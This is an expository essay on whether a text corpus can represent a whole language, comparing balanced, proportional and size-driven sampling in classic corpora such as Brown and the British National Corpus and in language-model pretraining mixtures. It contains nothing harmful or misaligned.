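# Can a training corpus represent a whole language? Text selection, frequency weighting and language models

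## What it means for a corpus to represent a language

A corpus is a collection of texts, including transcribed speech, assembled to study a language or train a computer model. An archive can hold any documents, but the makers of a corpus choose its texts to represent something larger, and in the most ambitious case an entire language. Váradi, in *Corpus Linguistics*, traces that ambition to the early 1960s, when the modern field began, and says it requires a corpus that models "the totality of language use of a speech community". Váradi calls this a tall order. Linguists have argued for decades over how to do it. In a public debate at Oxford, Randolph Quirk and Geoffrey Leech argued for carefully balanced corpora, while John Sinclair's side, which won according to oral tradition, argued for very large, open-ended ones.

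Language models have brought the question back. A language model is a program that learns from a corpus, usually an enormous one, to predict the next word of a text from the words before it. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on more than 15 trillion words and parts of words. At that scale, developers have mostly cared about finding enough text, and much less about what kind of text it is. Grieve, Bartl and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *The Sociolinguistic Foundations of Language Modeling* that hardly anyone had asked what language such a model is a model of. Developers described the language in their data, if at all, with phrases like "a broad swath of internet data". Grieve and colleagues propose that a model always models whatever variety of language its corpus represents, even if nobody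 has worked out which variety that is.

### Populations, dialects and registers

Grieve and colleagues treat a language as a population of texts, where "text" covers anything from a novel to a conversation. The population of a corpus is all the language its makers want it to represent, which may be as broad as English or as narrow as one politician's speeches.

Two important divisions within a population this large are dialect and register. A dialect is a kind of language defined by who speaks or writes it, such as people from one region, class or ethnic group. A register is a kind of language defined by the situation, such as conversation, news or academic prose. A Glasgow solicitor who drafts a contract and later argues about football has changed register but not dialect. Grieve and colleagues add the period in which people produced the language, so a compiler can define a population by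 dialect, register and period together, as in twentieth-century novels by Scottish women.

*Representativeness, balance and sampling*, a Lancaster University teaching unit on corpus design, quotes Leech's test, under which a corpus is representative if findings from it generalise to the language variety it is supposed to represent. If passives are twice as common as questions in the corpus, they should be twice as common in the variety too. The test is clear but hard to apply, because people build corpora when they cannot count everything in the variety itself. It also makes representation a matter of degree. Grieve and colleagues remark that a few conversation transcripts and emails from Great Britain do represent British English, "just not very well".

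### The Brown corpus

The Brown corpus, an early and small case, shows the practical steps most clearly. W. Nelson Francis and Henry Kucera compiled it at Brown University in 1963 and 1964. VARIENG's *The Standard Corpus of Present-Day Edited American English (the Brown Corpus)*, a reference entry from the University of Helsinki, calls it the first general computer-readable corpus for research on modern English. It contains 1,014,312 words, in 500 samples of a little over 2,000 words each, divided into 15 categories. Llama 3.1's training text was roughly fifteen million times as long.

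Francis and Kucera (1964), in *Brown Corpus Manual*, define the corpus's population as edited English prose printed in the United States during 1961, by writers who were, as far as they could tell, native speakers of American English. They left out verse and drama, as well as any fiction sample that was more than half dialogue. The population also excluded speech, so Brown never represented English as a whole, and Francis and Kucera did not say that it did.

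To sample at random, a compiler needs a sampling frame, which is a list of the members of the population that the compiler can reach. For most categories of Brown, the frame was the holdings of two libraries in Providence, the university's own and the Providence Athenaeum. For daily newspapers, Francis and Kucera used the New York Public Library's list of papers kept on microfilm, and they took some of the hobby and popular magazines from a large second-hand magazine shop in New York. A book that neither Providence library had bought could not be selected, so anyone who generalises from Brown to American publishing has to assume that the two libraries bought typical books.

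The Lancaster-Oslo/Bergen corpus, Brown's British counterpart, had a sampling frame much closer to its population. Johansson, Leech and Goodluck (1978), in *Manual of Information to Accompany the Lancaster-Oslo/Bergen Corpus of British English*, report that they drew books from the British National Bibliography and periodicals from a national press guide. They had to discard about 70% of the books they drew, because the bibliography covered several years and those books were not from 1961. The press guide listed so many small news-sheets that a random draw would have missed many of the important magazines, so they sampled mainly from its more general headings, and they admit that this biased the result toward major periodicals.

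Brown's 15 categories are strata, meaning parts of the population that the compilers sampled separately. Stratifying ensures that a corpus includes rare kinds of text. Five hundred random draws from everything in print could easily contain no science fiction. Brown has six samples of it because Francis and Kucera decided on that number in advance, then used tables of random numbers to choose the publications and pages.

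The figure of six, like the 44 for news reporting, 80 for learned writing and 9 for humour, came from opinions given at a conference in February 1963. Each participant said how many samples every category should have, and Francis and Kucera averaged the answers, with a few changes later on. Only the finer subdivisions followed figures for what American publishers had actually put out. So texts were chosen at random within each category, but the balance between categories rested on the judgement of a handful of scholars. Váradi shows that for Brown to be a statistically justified scale model of American writing, somebody would have had to establish that humour, with nine of the 500 samples, made up 1.8% of everything Americans wrote that year, and nobody had such a figure.

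Brown was useful nonetheless, and compilers have reused its design for other countries and decades. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) used a recent corpus of this family, BE21, which covers British English, as the human baseline for judging the style of text that language models write.

### What a model takes from its corpus

The first and longest stage in training a language model is pretraining. The model goes through the corpus as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and at each position assigns a probability to every possible next token. In an illustration from Jurafsky and Martin, a model might give 0.44 to "all" and 0.33 to "the" after "so long and thanks for". The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable in future.

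Training pulls a language model's probabilities toward the relative frequencies in its corpus. Suppose that a phrase occurs 100 times in the corpus and that "all" follows it 44 times. At each occurrence, the model's penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct token. The total penalty over the 100 occurrences is smallest when the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44. The match is approximate in practice, because most long phrases occur once or never and the model has to generalise from similar ones. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining in statistical terms, as producing a model that approximates the distribution of its training text. This procedure makes no reference to any language outside the corpus, so the model will give a low probability to a turn of phrase that is common in kitchens but rare in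 the corpus.

In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026) measured how a corpus's word frequencies affect a model trained on it. They trained small models from scratch on four corpora of web text and scored them on ten standard tests. The closer a corpus's word frequencies were to those of a test, the better the model did on it. Nearly every word in the tests occurred in all four corpora, so the corpora differed in how often they used those words. Because the corpora also differed in other ways, Kim and colleagues then filtered a single corpus, keeping the documents whose words best matched a group of seven tests, and trained every model on the same number of tokens. Scores on those seven tests rose each time the filter was tightened, while the average on four other tests showed no trend. These models had only been pretrained. Developers train chatbots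 further to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer, which also affects a chatbot's manner.

### Weights

Once a corpus has several parts, its makers have to settle how much of each part goes in. A single formula covers the choice, whether the parts are Brown's categories or a developer's sources:

P = w₁·P₁ + w₂·P₂ + … + wₙ·Pₙ

Here P₁ to Pₙ are the probability distributions of text in each part, and P is the distribution of the whole. The w's are the mixture weights, the shares of training tokens that come from each part, so none is negative and they add up to one. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) has the same formula for pretraining data. In practice, a developer picks a part at random, using the weights as probabilities, and then picks a passage from it. Leaving a part out, as Brown does with conversation, is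 the same as giving it a weight of zero.

If a developer doesn't adjust the weights, each source counts in proportion to the amount of text collected from it. *LinMix* (2026) calls these weights the "natural proportions", but they reflect the collection rather than how people use language. If a developer has a billion words of product listings and ten million words of telephone calls, the listings get a hundred times the weight, however much people use each kind of language. Machine-learning papers often call this practice proportional sampling, but linguists use that phrase for taking each kind of language in the proportion in which people use it. Size-proportional mixing is a safer name for the machine-learning practice. To raise a small source far above its share, a developer has to repeat its text, and the benefit shrinks after a few passes.

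How often the passive voice appears in a corpus depends heavily on how much of each register the corpus contains. Biber (1993), in *Representativeness in corpus design*, analysed how grammatical features vary within and across texts, as a basis for deciding what a corpus should contain. By Biber's counts, passives occur 4.2 times per 1,000 words in conversation and 17.0 times in academic prose. In a corpus made up of only these two registers, the rate would be about 5.5 per 1,000 if 90% of the words were conversation (0.9 × 4.2 + 0.1 × 17.0) and about 15.7 if 90% were academic prose (0.1 × 4.2 + 0.9 × 17.0). Each 10% of the corpus shifted from conversation to academic prose adds 1.28 passives per 1,000 words.

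Two compilers could use the same texts and count without error, but if they gave conversation different weights, one could report nearly three times as many passives in English as the other. Which figure is closer depends on how much of English is conversation, and they would have to find that out from a source other than the corpus.

The weights given to different registers affect a language model's predictions more in some contexts than in others, because the preceding words are evidence about the register. Suppose a model fits the two-register corpus perfectly, and a text opens with a sentence that is fifty times as common in academic prose as in conversation. If the training corpus is 90% conversation, Bayes' rule still gives an 85% chance that the text is academic (0.1 × 50 against 0.9 × 1). If the corpus is 90% academic prose, the chance is over 99%, so the model's predictions will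 be much the same with either corpus. If the opening is instead equally common in both registers, the chance that the text is academic is 10% with the first corpus and 90% with the second, and the predictions depend heavily on the weights. The weights therefore determine what the model treats as ordinary English when the context gives little evidence of the register.

### Five views

People who build corpora disagree about how to weight different kinds of text, and about whether any weighting can make a corpus represent a whole language. One view is that a corpus should match the proportions of use, so if most of the language people meet is conversation, most of the corpus should be conversation. Biber and those who agree with him want a corpus to cover the full range of a language's texts, including kinds that people seldom use. Sinclair and those who agree with him would collect as much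 text as possible, expecting a large enough corpus to balance itself, an assumption that Lancaster University's unit calls "arguably unwarranted". Many developers of language models choose the weights that produce the best model, and the survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) treats this as the goal of weighting. Some would give up the idea of representing a whole language because of Noam Chomsky's objection, described in Lancaster University's *Corpus Representativeness*, that any corpus is a small and skewed sample of a potentially infinite population.

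## The case for sampling text in proportion to use

A pollster who wants to know how a country will vote needs a sample with roughly the country's mix of ages, regions and incomes. Proportional sampling applies the same standard to language. Váradi calls this the principle of proportionality and objects to calling a corpus "representative" without it, because the word already has a clear meaning for statisticians and the public.

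The main advantage of a proportional corpus is that it gives accurate figures even for features its builders never planned to study. If each register has the right share, the overall frequencies of passives, questions, swear words and anything else someone later decides to count will be correct, apart from chance error. With the wrong shares, a figure is correct only by luck, as the passives showed.

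If a corpus contains too much academic prose, a linguist could correct for this by giving those texts less weight in the analysis. Survey statisticians often interview extra people from a small group and then give their answers less weight when calculating national figures. But to choose the right weight, the linguist has to know academic prose's real share of the language. So anyone who wants to make a claim about English as a whole needs the true proportions, either when collecting the texts or when analysing them.

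Sinclair (2004), in *Corpus and Text*, gives an example of how the wrong proportions of text can skew results. Around 1980 a sponsor of one of Sinclair's early corpora asked for plenty of "good writing", so the compilers included a lot of literary fiction. When they later used the corpus to write a grammar for learners of English, verbs like "wail", "bark" and "grin" were overrepresented as ways of introducing speech. They could roughly correct for this only because they had kept good records of what was in the corpus.

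The argument also applies to language models, at least in pretraining. A model does best on language with the same make-up as its corpus, so the best mixture weights for predicting everyday use are the proportions of everyday use. Suppose people's language is 90% conversation and 10% academic prose, but a developer trains a model on the reverse proportions. If the model learned its corpus perfectly, its extra loss would average at most about 2.5 bits per text (0.8 × log₂ 9), where one bit is the loss on an outcome the model gave a probability of one half. This limit is the same whatever the length of the text, because the weights stop mattering once the text has made its register clear. The extra loss would be a negligible share of the total for a long document, but could be a noticeable share for a two-line message.

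### Váradi's circle

The right proportions are hard to find out. Suppose somebody wanted to check the Brown corpus's 1.8% share for humour. Nobody can read everything Americans wrote in 1961, so they would need a sample. But they could trust the share of humour in the sample only if the sample were proportional, and to make it proportional they would need the figure they were looking for.

Váradi considers this a logical problem, and a worse one than the amount of text. Dividing the population into strata doesn't help, because the compiler still has to set a target for each stratum. The choice of strata adds another problem, because a separate category for reviews of travel books would guarantee that some are included, while a single category for all reviews would leave that to chance.

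Sinclair goes further and denies that an unlimited population has any "correct proportions" at all. Váradi's paper contains the reasonable reply that theoretical linguists may study all possible sentences but corpus linguists study actual ones. People need time to speak and write, so they produced a finite amount of language in Britain in 1991. Once we decide whether to count words, minutes or texts, conversation has a definite share of that total, even if nobody knows what it is.

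### Sampling speakers instead of texts

Váradi proposes sampling speakers, because governments have already counted them. A census gives people's ages, genders, schooling and the kinds of places where they live, so a compiler can choose a group of speakers who match it and record everything they say. The compiler can then measure how much of their talk is gossip or haggling instead of guessing in advance.

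A compiler who samples speakers doesn't need a list of the kinds of language that exist. Kilgarriff (2014), in *Testing how representative a particular corpus is*, a message to a mailing list for corpus linguists, called it "wildly optimistic" to talk of representing general English when nobody knows all its "corners and niches". Sampling speakers partly answers this objection, because the recordings can include niches that nobody had thought of.

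The compilers of the British National Corpus, a collection of about 100 million words from the early 1990s, used this method for part of its speech. As far as they knew, nobody had tried it before. According to the *BNC User Reference Guide*, they recruited 124 people aged 15 or over from across the United Kingdom, aiming for equal numbers of men and women and equal numbers from each of six age groups and four social classes. Each recruit carried a portable tape recorder for two to seven days and recorded as many conversations as possible. Where they could, recruits told the other speakers only afterwards, and the team erased the recording if anyone objected. The team collected about 700 hours of tape and 4.2 million words from well over a thousand speakers. A thousand recruits would have been statistically better, but the team would have had to transcribe 50 to 100 million words.

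This sample was not proportional either. It aimed for equal numbers of recruits from each social class, although the classes were not equally large. The results didn't match the quotas anyway, since recruits from the highest class collected 32% of the words and those from the lowest 15%, while men collected 41%. A linguist can correct for these imbalances by reweighting the speakers with census figures, but it is harder to make up for the short recording period. One contributor to *Testing how representative a particular corpus is* remarked that even a two-week recording of one's own language would miss obvious yearly events like Christmas. Tape recordings also leave out what people read and write, so for a proportional sample of all of someone's language, the team would have had to collect letters, newspapers and office memos too.

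Conversation makes up 4.3% of the British National Corpus, although its compilers describe it as the dominant part of the language that people produce and receive. They agreed that a general corpus should ideally have a high proportion of speech, but transcribing speech costs far more than acquiring written text.

In *The Spoken BNC2014*, Love, Dembry and colleagues (2017) report that they gave up on fixed targets when they collected new British conversations between 2012 and 2016. They took whatever recordings volunteers sent from their phones, watched for serious gaps, and advertised for the missing groups. The resulting corpus has 11.5 million words from 668 speakers and is better balanced than the 1994 one, though very few of the speakers came from Scotland, Wales or Northern Ireland. They argue that the 1994 compilers had in practice done much the same, collecting all they could and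 accepting the imbalances, and that the cost of recording speech left those compilers no other reasonable choice.

### Production and reception

Recording ordinary people misses most of the speech that few people produce and many hear, such as lectures, court hearings and broadcast interviews. The British compilers therefore added 6.2 million words of speech chosen by type of occasion. They divided these words equally between education, business, public life and leisure, without basing the shares on any measurement of use.

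How much space private conversation deserves in a corpus depends on what "use" means. Production weighting counts a text once each time somebody produces it, while reception weighting counts it once for each person who hears or reads it. Suppose a private chat between two people is as long as a newspaper article that 500,000 people read. The two count equally by production, but by reception the chat counts twice, because each person listens to the other, and the article counts 500,000 times.

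Counting texts by production and by reception gives very different results even when chats vastly outnumber articles. Suppose people in a region have a million chats on the day the article appears. By production, the article is one text in 1,000,001, and a random sample of a thousand texts would almost certainly miss it. By reception, the chats count for two million and the article for 500,000, so the article makes up 20% of the total and would appear about 200 times in a random sample of a thousand. Nobody wants 200 copies of one article in a corpus, so the compiler would have to fill those places with other articles and decide which ones are similar enough to stand in for it.

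Leech (2007), in *New resources, or just better old ones?*, proposed counting communicative events, in each of which one receiver takes in a text, so that a broadcast with a million listeners counts as a million events. Leech had worked on the British National Corpus, whose compilers had already tried to take readership into account. They drew about half of the books at random from a list of books in print and chose most of the rest from bestseller lists, prize shortlists and records of library loans. But they didn't sample in strict proportion to sales, because a few titles sell enormously and most sell little, so the corpus would have had a very narrow range. They also allowed no author more than 120,000 words.

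They also planned for fiction and other imaginative writing to make up 25% of the written part, although publishers' catalogues suggested that the real share was well below that. They justified this by literature's cultural influence, which is a judgement of importance, and Váradi objects to such judgements because nobody has a way to measure them. hellog's *BNC の強みと弱み* (2012) reports a lecture in Tokyo in which Leech listed among the corpus's failures that its design criteria "were never totally achieved". It also reports that he had a theory of representativeness but thought that the final judgement was "impressionistic".

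Sinclair asks whether a corpus of British English should contain more text from *The Sun*, a tabloid newspaper, than from any other source, since by some claims it is the document an ordinary English person is most likely to look at. Anyone who thinks a corpus should reflect what people read has to say yes or show that the claim about readership is wrong. A compiler who refuses because the paper's style is a poor model for writing is prescribing how people ought to write, and risks building a corpus that reflects the compiler's own preferences. A fairer reason to hesitate, which Sinclair also raises, is that people give different publications different amounts of attention. A circulation figure gives the number of copies but not how many of the articles people read.

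Others prefer to count production. *Corpora and Representativeness* (Raineri and Debras, 2019) introduces a set of papers in which every contributor who addressed the question favoured production. One worried that reception weighting brings in a lot of deliberately unusual language, which readers recognise as unusual and don't adopt. Another pointed out that counting production keeps a few prominent writers from dominating the corpus. These are good reasons if the aim is to describe how people speak and write, but weaker ones if it is to estimate which words a typical adult has come across, because each of the article's 500,000 readers came across its words.

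### Measuring use first

Compilers in Japan avoided Váradi's circle with less work by asking people about their conversations before recording any. For the Corpus of Everyday Japanese Conversation, Koiso, Tsuchiya and colleagues, in *Survey of Conversational Behavior*, had 243 adults in the Tokyo area write down every conversation they had, from waking until going to sleep, on two working days and one day off. The participants also noted each conversation's length and place, who took part, and what they were doing at the time. They listed 9,272 conversations, or nearly 13 per person per day.

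Chats made up 62% of the conversations, business talks and consultations 32%, meetings about 3% and classes 2%. People had 35% of their conversations at home and 30% at work or school. Koiso and colleagues used these figures to draft the corpus's targets of 60% chats, 30% business talks and consultations, and 10% meetings and classes.

Only 12% of the conversations in the diaries lasted more than an hour. But if each conversation lasted about the midpoint of the range its participant ticked, those long ones took up more than half of the total conversation time. A compiler who sampled by number of conversations would therefore build quite a different corpus from one who sampled by hours, even using the same survey.

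The number of people present has a similar effect. A meeting of ten people is five times as likely as a chat between two to get into somebody's diary, so a diary survey of this kind already leans toward reception. In the diaries, 57% of the conversations were between two people. Dividing each entry by the number of people present removes the effect and raises the share to about 73%. Samples of speakers like the British one lean the same way, because a large gathering is more likely to include someone with a tape recorder.

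The finished corpus came out in 2022. *Design and Evaluation of the Corpus of Everyday Japanese Conversation* (Koiso, Amatani and colleagues, 2022) reports that it has 200 hours of speech from 862 people, in 577 conversations totalling about 2.4 million words. Most of it comes from 40 recruits, balanced by age and gender, who each recorded around 15 hours of conversation over about three months. The team then picked four or five hours from each recruit's recordings.

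Koiso, Den and colleagues, in *Construction of the Corpus of Everyday Japanese Conversation*, compared their corpus with the survey when they had 94 hours. The share of chats was about 11 percentage points too high, while business talks were 11 points too low and conversations between two people about 14 points too low. Children and teenagers were also scarce. The team therefore added ten hours of business meetings and five hours of conversation among schoolchildren. By the end, the amounts of time in chats, business talks and meetings were close to the survey, but there was still too little talk at home, at work and at school, and too much in places like restaurants.

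Recruits' difficulties in recording at work explain part of this, but the shortage of talk at home was deliberate. Koiso and colleagues had good figures for use and enough recordings of talk at home to match them. They kept less than the survey called for because the corpus would have had too many family dinners, and they wanted more variety, such as family conversations in other places. Biber rejects proportional sampling for much the same reason.

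For print, compilers can sometimes count the population of texts directly. For one part of the Balanced Corpus of Contemporary Written Japanese, from the same national institute, compilers sampled at random from the books, magazines and newspapers published in Japan between 2001 and 2005, after estimating how much text each medium contained. For another part, they sampled books held by public libraries in Tokyo, which are closer to what people read. Neither part includes private writing, for which nobody has lists to sample from.

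The Czech National Corpus project used surveys of what Czechs read to set the shares of fiction, specialist writing and journalism in its early corpora, and the National Corpus of Polish also relied on readership surveys for its balanced part. The Czech team later concluded that they could not know the real proportions and dropped the method. They divided SYN2015, a corpus of 100 million words meant to represent Czech writing from 2010 to 2014, equally between fiction, non-fiction, and newspapers and magazines. This split was arbitrary, though close to the shares in their earlier corpora. They still made some allowance for what people read by accepting novels first published up to 75 years earlier if a publisher had reissued them within the last 25.

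Compilers can also copy weights like these from another corpus without measuring them again. The compilers of the Thai National Corpus had no way of knowing the proportions of Thai writing, so they adopted the British plan of 75% informative and 25% imaginative text because they believed that people generally read and write more informative text.

### Votes as a measure of reading

Developers of language models have also tried something like reception weighting, in a much cruder form. For GPT-2 (2019), OpenAI built a corpus called WebText from web pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to and voted for. Sharoff (2020), in *Know thy corpus!*, studied OpenWebText, a public replica of 8.7 billion words that includes any page whose link received at least three votes. Unlike an ordinary web crawl, votes give developers some evidence that a person looked at a page and thought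 it worth other people's time.

This differs greatly from Leech's proposal, though. The votes decide only whether a page is included, so a page with three votes counts as much as one with thirty thousand. The voters are whoever uses Reddit, without quotas for age and class like the British ones. People also vote for links, and conversations at home have none, so the kind of language that filled the Japanese diaries is excluded entirely.

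Sharoff compared OpenWebText with Wikipedia and a general crawl of British websites by automatically sorting the words of each into topics. Three of the most prominent topics in OpenWebText were current news in the United States. "Trump" was among its 150 most common words, close in frequency to "why" and "against". Education, government services and advertising were more prominent in the British crawl, whose pages were not selected by Reddit votes. Sharoff attributes this partly to educational and government sites being easier to download.

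## The case for covering every kind of text

Biber estimates that if a corpus sampled English texts in the proportions in which people produce them, roughly 90% would be conversations and 3% would be letters and notes. Newspapers, magazines, novels, academic prose, lectures, broadcasts and everything else would make up the remaining 7%. A corpus of 500 texts, the number in the Brown corpus, would then contain about 450 conversations, 15 letters and notes, and 35 texts of all other kinds.

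Biber thinks such a corpus would represent English badly, because he defines representativeness as the extent to which a corpus includes "the full range of variability in a population". By this definition, a corpus needs every kind of text, and enough of each to show how the language varies within that kind. A corpus with 450 chats and no contracts falls short, even if people write very few contracts.

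Biber rejects proportions partly because frequency is a poor guide to influence. Few people write books, newspapers or news broadcasts, but these have much more influence than their share of all texts suggests. This argument is weakened by the fact that the 90% estimate counts texts by production. Weighting by reception would raise the share of widely read texts without any judgement of their importance. Atkins, Clear and Ostler, in a 1992 article excerpted in the teaching unit *Corpus representativeness and balance*, add that what people hear and read probably has a great influence on what they say and write. That is a good reason to care about influence, but compilers can't derive numerical weights from it.

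Biber's other reason is that most of the variation in a language lies in the rare 10%. Conversations are linguistically similar, so the four-hundredth adds little, while a contract, a sermon and a physics paper differ a great deal from one another. Linguists mostly study such differences. Few need the average rate of passives across all of English, but a grammar book should tell readers that academic prose has four times as many as conversation. Biber says that figures for the language as a whole are not usually of interest. They are useful for estimating how often a typical person meets a word, however, and for that purpose the case for proportional sampling still holds.

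### Biber's procedure

A compiler who follows Biber first defines the population, then divides it into strata by the situations in which people use language. The strata depend on whether people are speaking, writing or reading from a script, whether the result is published, and whether the setting is private or institutional. They also depend on who is addressing whom, whether the audience can reply, how factual the text is, and its purpose and topic. A dinner-table chat is private speech between people who can answer each other, while a physics textbook is published writing for readers the author will mostly never meet.

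A compiler can answer these questions without examining the grammar of any text. Lancaster University's teaching unit explains that this matters because a count of passives would only reflect the compilers' choices if they had picked texts for having plenty of passives.

The compiler next builds a pilot corpus with some texts from every stratum. The compiler counts grammatical features in it to see how much they vary within texts, between texts and between strata, then uses the results to decide how many texts to collect and how long they should be. Samples of about 2,000 words are usually long enough for common features, but rare ones need more. After collecting more texts, the compiler measures again and revises the design, and can repeat the cycle as often as money allows.

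Measurement can also show that a stratum is too broad. In the collection that Raineri and Debras introduced, Julien Perrez and colleagues compared the language of parliamentary debates, televised debates and ordinary citizens talking about politics. The three differed so much that the researchers treat "political discourse" as a label for several registers. A compiler who had planned a single stratum for politics would have to split it.

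*Exploring Methods for Evaluating Corpus Representativeness* describes a small corpus that Gray, Egbert and Biber built in much this way. They surveyed academic journals to find out what types of article existed, and used the survey to set their strata. They then collected 270 research articles, about two million words, from philosophy, history, political science, applied linguistics, biology and physics. They classified every article by features such as its type of research and the nature of its data, and compared the results with the survey.

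### How many texts are enough

The number of texts a corpus needs depends on how much a feature varies from one text to the next. Suppose a compiler draws n texts at random, and let s be the standard deviation of the feature's rate, which is roughly how far a typical text is from the average. The average in the sample will then usually be within t × s/√n of the true average, where t is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Biber sets this margin equal to the largest error the compiler will tolerate, te, and solves for n:

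n = (s·t/te)²

Estimating how often conditional clauses occur, such as those beginning with "if", takes many texts because their frequency varies widely from text to text. Biber found an average of 2.5 per 1,000 words, with a standard deviation of 2.2. He tolerates an error of 5% of the average, or 0.125, so the formula gives (2.2 × 1.96 / 0.125)², or about 1,190 texts.

Nouns are common in every kind of text, and their standard deviation is only about a fifth of their average, so the same 5% margin requires (0.2 × 1.96 / 0.05)², or about 60 texts. A corpus of 500 texts would be more than large enough for nouns but leave a margin of about 8% for conditional clauses. Halving the margin takes four times as many texts.

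The formula works for the rate of a feature but not for the number of different words in a language. Most words are rare, so a compiler keeps finding new ones as a corpus grows. In their chapter *Distribution Considerations*, Egbert, Biber and Gray (2022) advise that "bigger is better" for studies of words.

### Dividing a corpus between registers

Biber also uses variation to decide how to divide a corpus. In an example with 200 texts and three registers, he allots texts to each register in proportion to how much grammatical features vary within it. Conversation gets 61 texts, fiction 64 and academic prose 75. A corpus of 200 texts that followed his estimate of actual use would contain 180 conversations.

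Survey statisticians also give more of a sample to groups that vary more, but to estimate an overall average they multiply each group's variation by its size, which Biber's rule leaves out. Suppose conversation made up 90% of a population, and fiction and academic prose 5% each. With the variation implied by Biber's example, the statisticians' rule would divide 200 texts into about 178 of conversation, 10 of fiction and 12 of academic prose.

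Which allocation is better depends on what is being estimated. Even if a linguist reweighted the registers correctly, the chance error in an overall average would be about 1.6 times as large with Biber's allocation as with the statisticians'. For academic prose alone, the chance error would be about 2.5 times as large with the statisticians' 12 texts as with Biber's 75.

An even split would have given each register about 67 texts, so the measurements changed no register's share by more than eight texts. The list of registers matters much more. If the compiler had counted general, crime, science and romantic fiction as four registers, each half as varied as fiction as a whole, fiction would have received 97 of the 200 texts instead of 64, even though the language was the same.

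Egbert, Biber and Gray criticised the billion-word Corpus of Contemporary American English for containing no everyday conversation, emails, text messages or workplace talk. Mark Davies, who compiled the corpus, replies in a hostile review of their book, *Designing and Evaluating Language Corpora*, that nobody covers everything (Davies, 2023). Most people see more roadside billboards in a month than poems, and probably more restaurant menus than Westerns, but some compilers consider poetry essential and hardly anyone collects menus.

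A stratum as narrow as menus would also be tiny beside the eight genres in Davies's corpus, which have at least 120 million words each, and comparisons between menus and those genres would be hard to trust. Biber's cycle of measurement can help a compiler decide whether to split a stratum, but not whether to include menus at all. A list of text types also goes out of date. The British National Corpus, which dates from 1994, contained nothing from the web, and its written part was not updated until 2021.

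### The dispute over "representative"

One of Váradi's two main objections to Biber is that Biber has redefined "representative", an established term, which "hardly does credit to the field". Members of the public who expected a representative corpus to give the right averages for English would greatly overestimate how common passives are if they took a plain average over Biber's 200 texts.

Egbert, Biber and Gray dispute that "representative" ever had one clear meaning. In *Approaches to Representativeness in Previous Corpus Linguistic Research*, they find little agreement even among statisticians, and list ten ways in which corpus linguists have used the term. One is a "miniature of the population", which is what Váradi wants, and another is "coverage of the population's heterogeneity", which is close to Biber's definition. They conclude that people have to specify what they mean by "representative"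 before they can judge a sample by it. This is a fair defence of Biber's use of the word, but Váradi's worry about the public remains, because a compiler who doesn't say which meaning is intended will still mislead most readers.

Váradi also objects that Biber lets in subjective judgements of importance, like the one that gave fiction its large share of the British National Corpus. He compares careful random selection within strata whose shares were set by such judgements to looking for a lost key where the light is. He finds it disingenuous to fault proportional sampling for failing to reflect importance, since it was never meant to.

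This is a strong objection to the argument from influence, but Biber could drop that argument without much loss. The allocation of 61, 64 and 75 texts depends on measured variation and requires no opinion about whether novels matter more than chats. Choosing which registers to list still requires judgement, as the billboards and menus show. For speech, Váradi's own proposal to sample speakers avoids the need for such a list. Lancaster University's unit concedes that for now the representativeness of a corpus is "a statement of belief rather than fact".

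Egbert, Biber and Gray later redefined representativeness, in the *Introduction* to their 2022 book, as the extent to which a corpus permits accurate and meaningful generalisations about the patterns typical of some area of language use. They divide it into domain considerations, which concern whether the corpus has the right kinds of text, and distribution considerations, which concern whether it represents how the feature under study is spread across those texts. The second depends on having enough texts. Leech, in the interview *Principles and applications of Corpus Linguistics*, also thought of representativeness as a matter of degree, and preferred the word "representativity" because it suggested a scale.

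Under this definition, a corpus can be good for nouns in newspapers and poor for conditional clauses in speech. Nobody can say how well a corpus represents English without naming what they want to find out. Egbert and colleagues, in *Corpus Design and Representativeness in Practice*, tie representativeness to a specific research goal. In a passage that Davies quotes, they call representing an entire language in one corpus a "daunting task" and say that the corpora claiming to do it have clearly fallen short. They answer Váradi partly by aiming for less than Biber did in 1993.

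Gray and colleagues could use Wikipedia to test the two parts separately, because researchers can download all of it and compare any sample with the whole. At the time it had about 5.3 million articles and 2.4 billion words. They planned 16 sample corpora, combining four selection methods, two of them random, with four sizes, from about 53 articles to about 53,000. They planned to compare the rates of common words, rare words and several grammatical features in each sample with the rates in Wikipedia as a whole.

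Egbert and colleagues report in *The Influence of Domain and Distribution Considerations on Corpus Representativeness* that larger samples and better selection gave a more accurate picture only of the texts they were sampling from. Neither could correct for differences between those texts and the ones they wanted to describe. Likewise, ten times as many books from the two Providence libraries would not have made the Brown corpus a better guide to the books that neither library had bought.

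### What this means for a language model

Biber's view suggests giving every register a minimum share of a language model's training tokens, and the rest to the registers that vary most.

The mixture formula supports the minimum. If a register has weight w in the corpus, the mixture gives any text in that register at least w times the probability that a perfect model of that register alone would give it. So if the model has learned its corpus perfectly, its extra loss on such a text is at most log₂(1/w) bits. For a register with 2% of the corpus, the limit is 5.6 bits per text, which is very little over a whole document. Raising the share to 20% lowers the limit by only 3.3 bits. With a weight of zero, there is no limit. A small share therefore prevents most of the harm from getting the proportions wrong, and a developer can set one without knowing how often people use the register.

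This assumes that the model has learned each register perfectly, which takes a lot of text if the register is highly varied. Biber's 1,190 texts are enough to estimate one average rate, but they would be far too few for a model, which has to learn the whole vocabulary and which words go together. This is the reason to take the remaining tokens from the most varied registers. A developer could identify them from a pilot corpus, as Biber does, although grammatical counts may not be the best measure of what is hard for a model to learn.

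Biber's argument against proportional sampling is also weaker at this scale. In a corpus of a million words, 7% is 70,000 words, or 35 samples of 2,000 words for novels, newspapers, academic papers and everything else. In a corpus the size of Llama 3.1's, 15 trillion tokens, 7% is about a trillion tokens. If Biber's estimates held for tokens as well as texts, a developer could follow them and still have plenty of text from the rare registers. The developer would struggle to find 13.5 trillion tokens of conversation, so conversation, the most common register, is the most likely to need a guaranteed minimum.

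## The case for collecting as much of the web as possible

A compiler who follows Biber still has to use judgement to list the registers and decide how much text each one gets. Váradi describes a school of corpus builders who deny that any principled balance exists. They gather whatever text they can get and appeal to the law of large numbers, hoping that a big enough corpus will balance itself. Even Leech, who defended balanced corpora, accepted part of their premise. *Size matters*, by Corpas Pastor and Seghiri, opens with Leech's remark that the assumption of representativeness "must be regarded largely as an act of faith".

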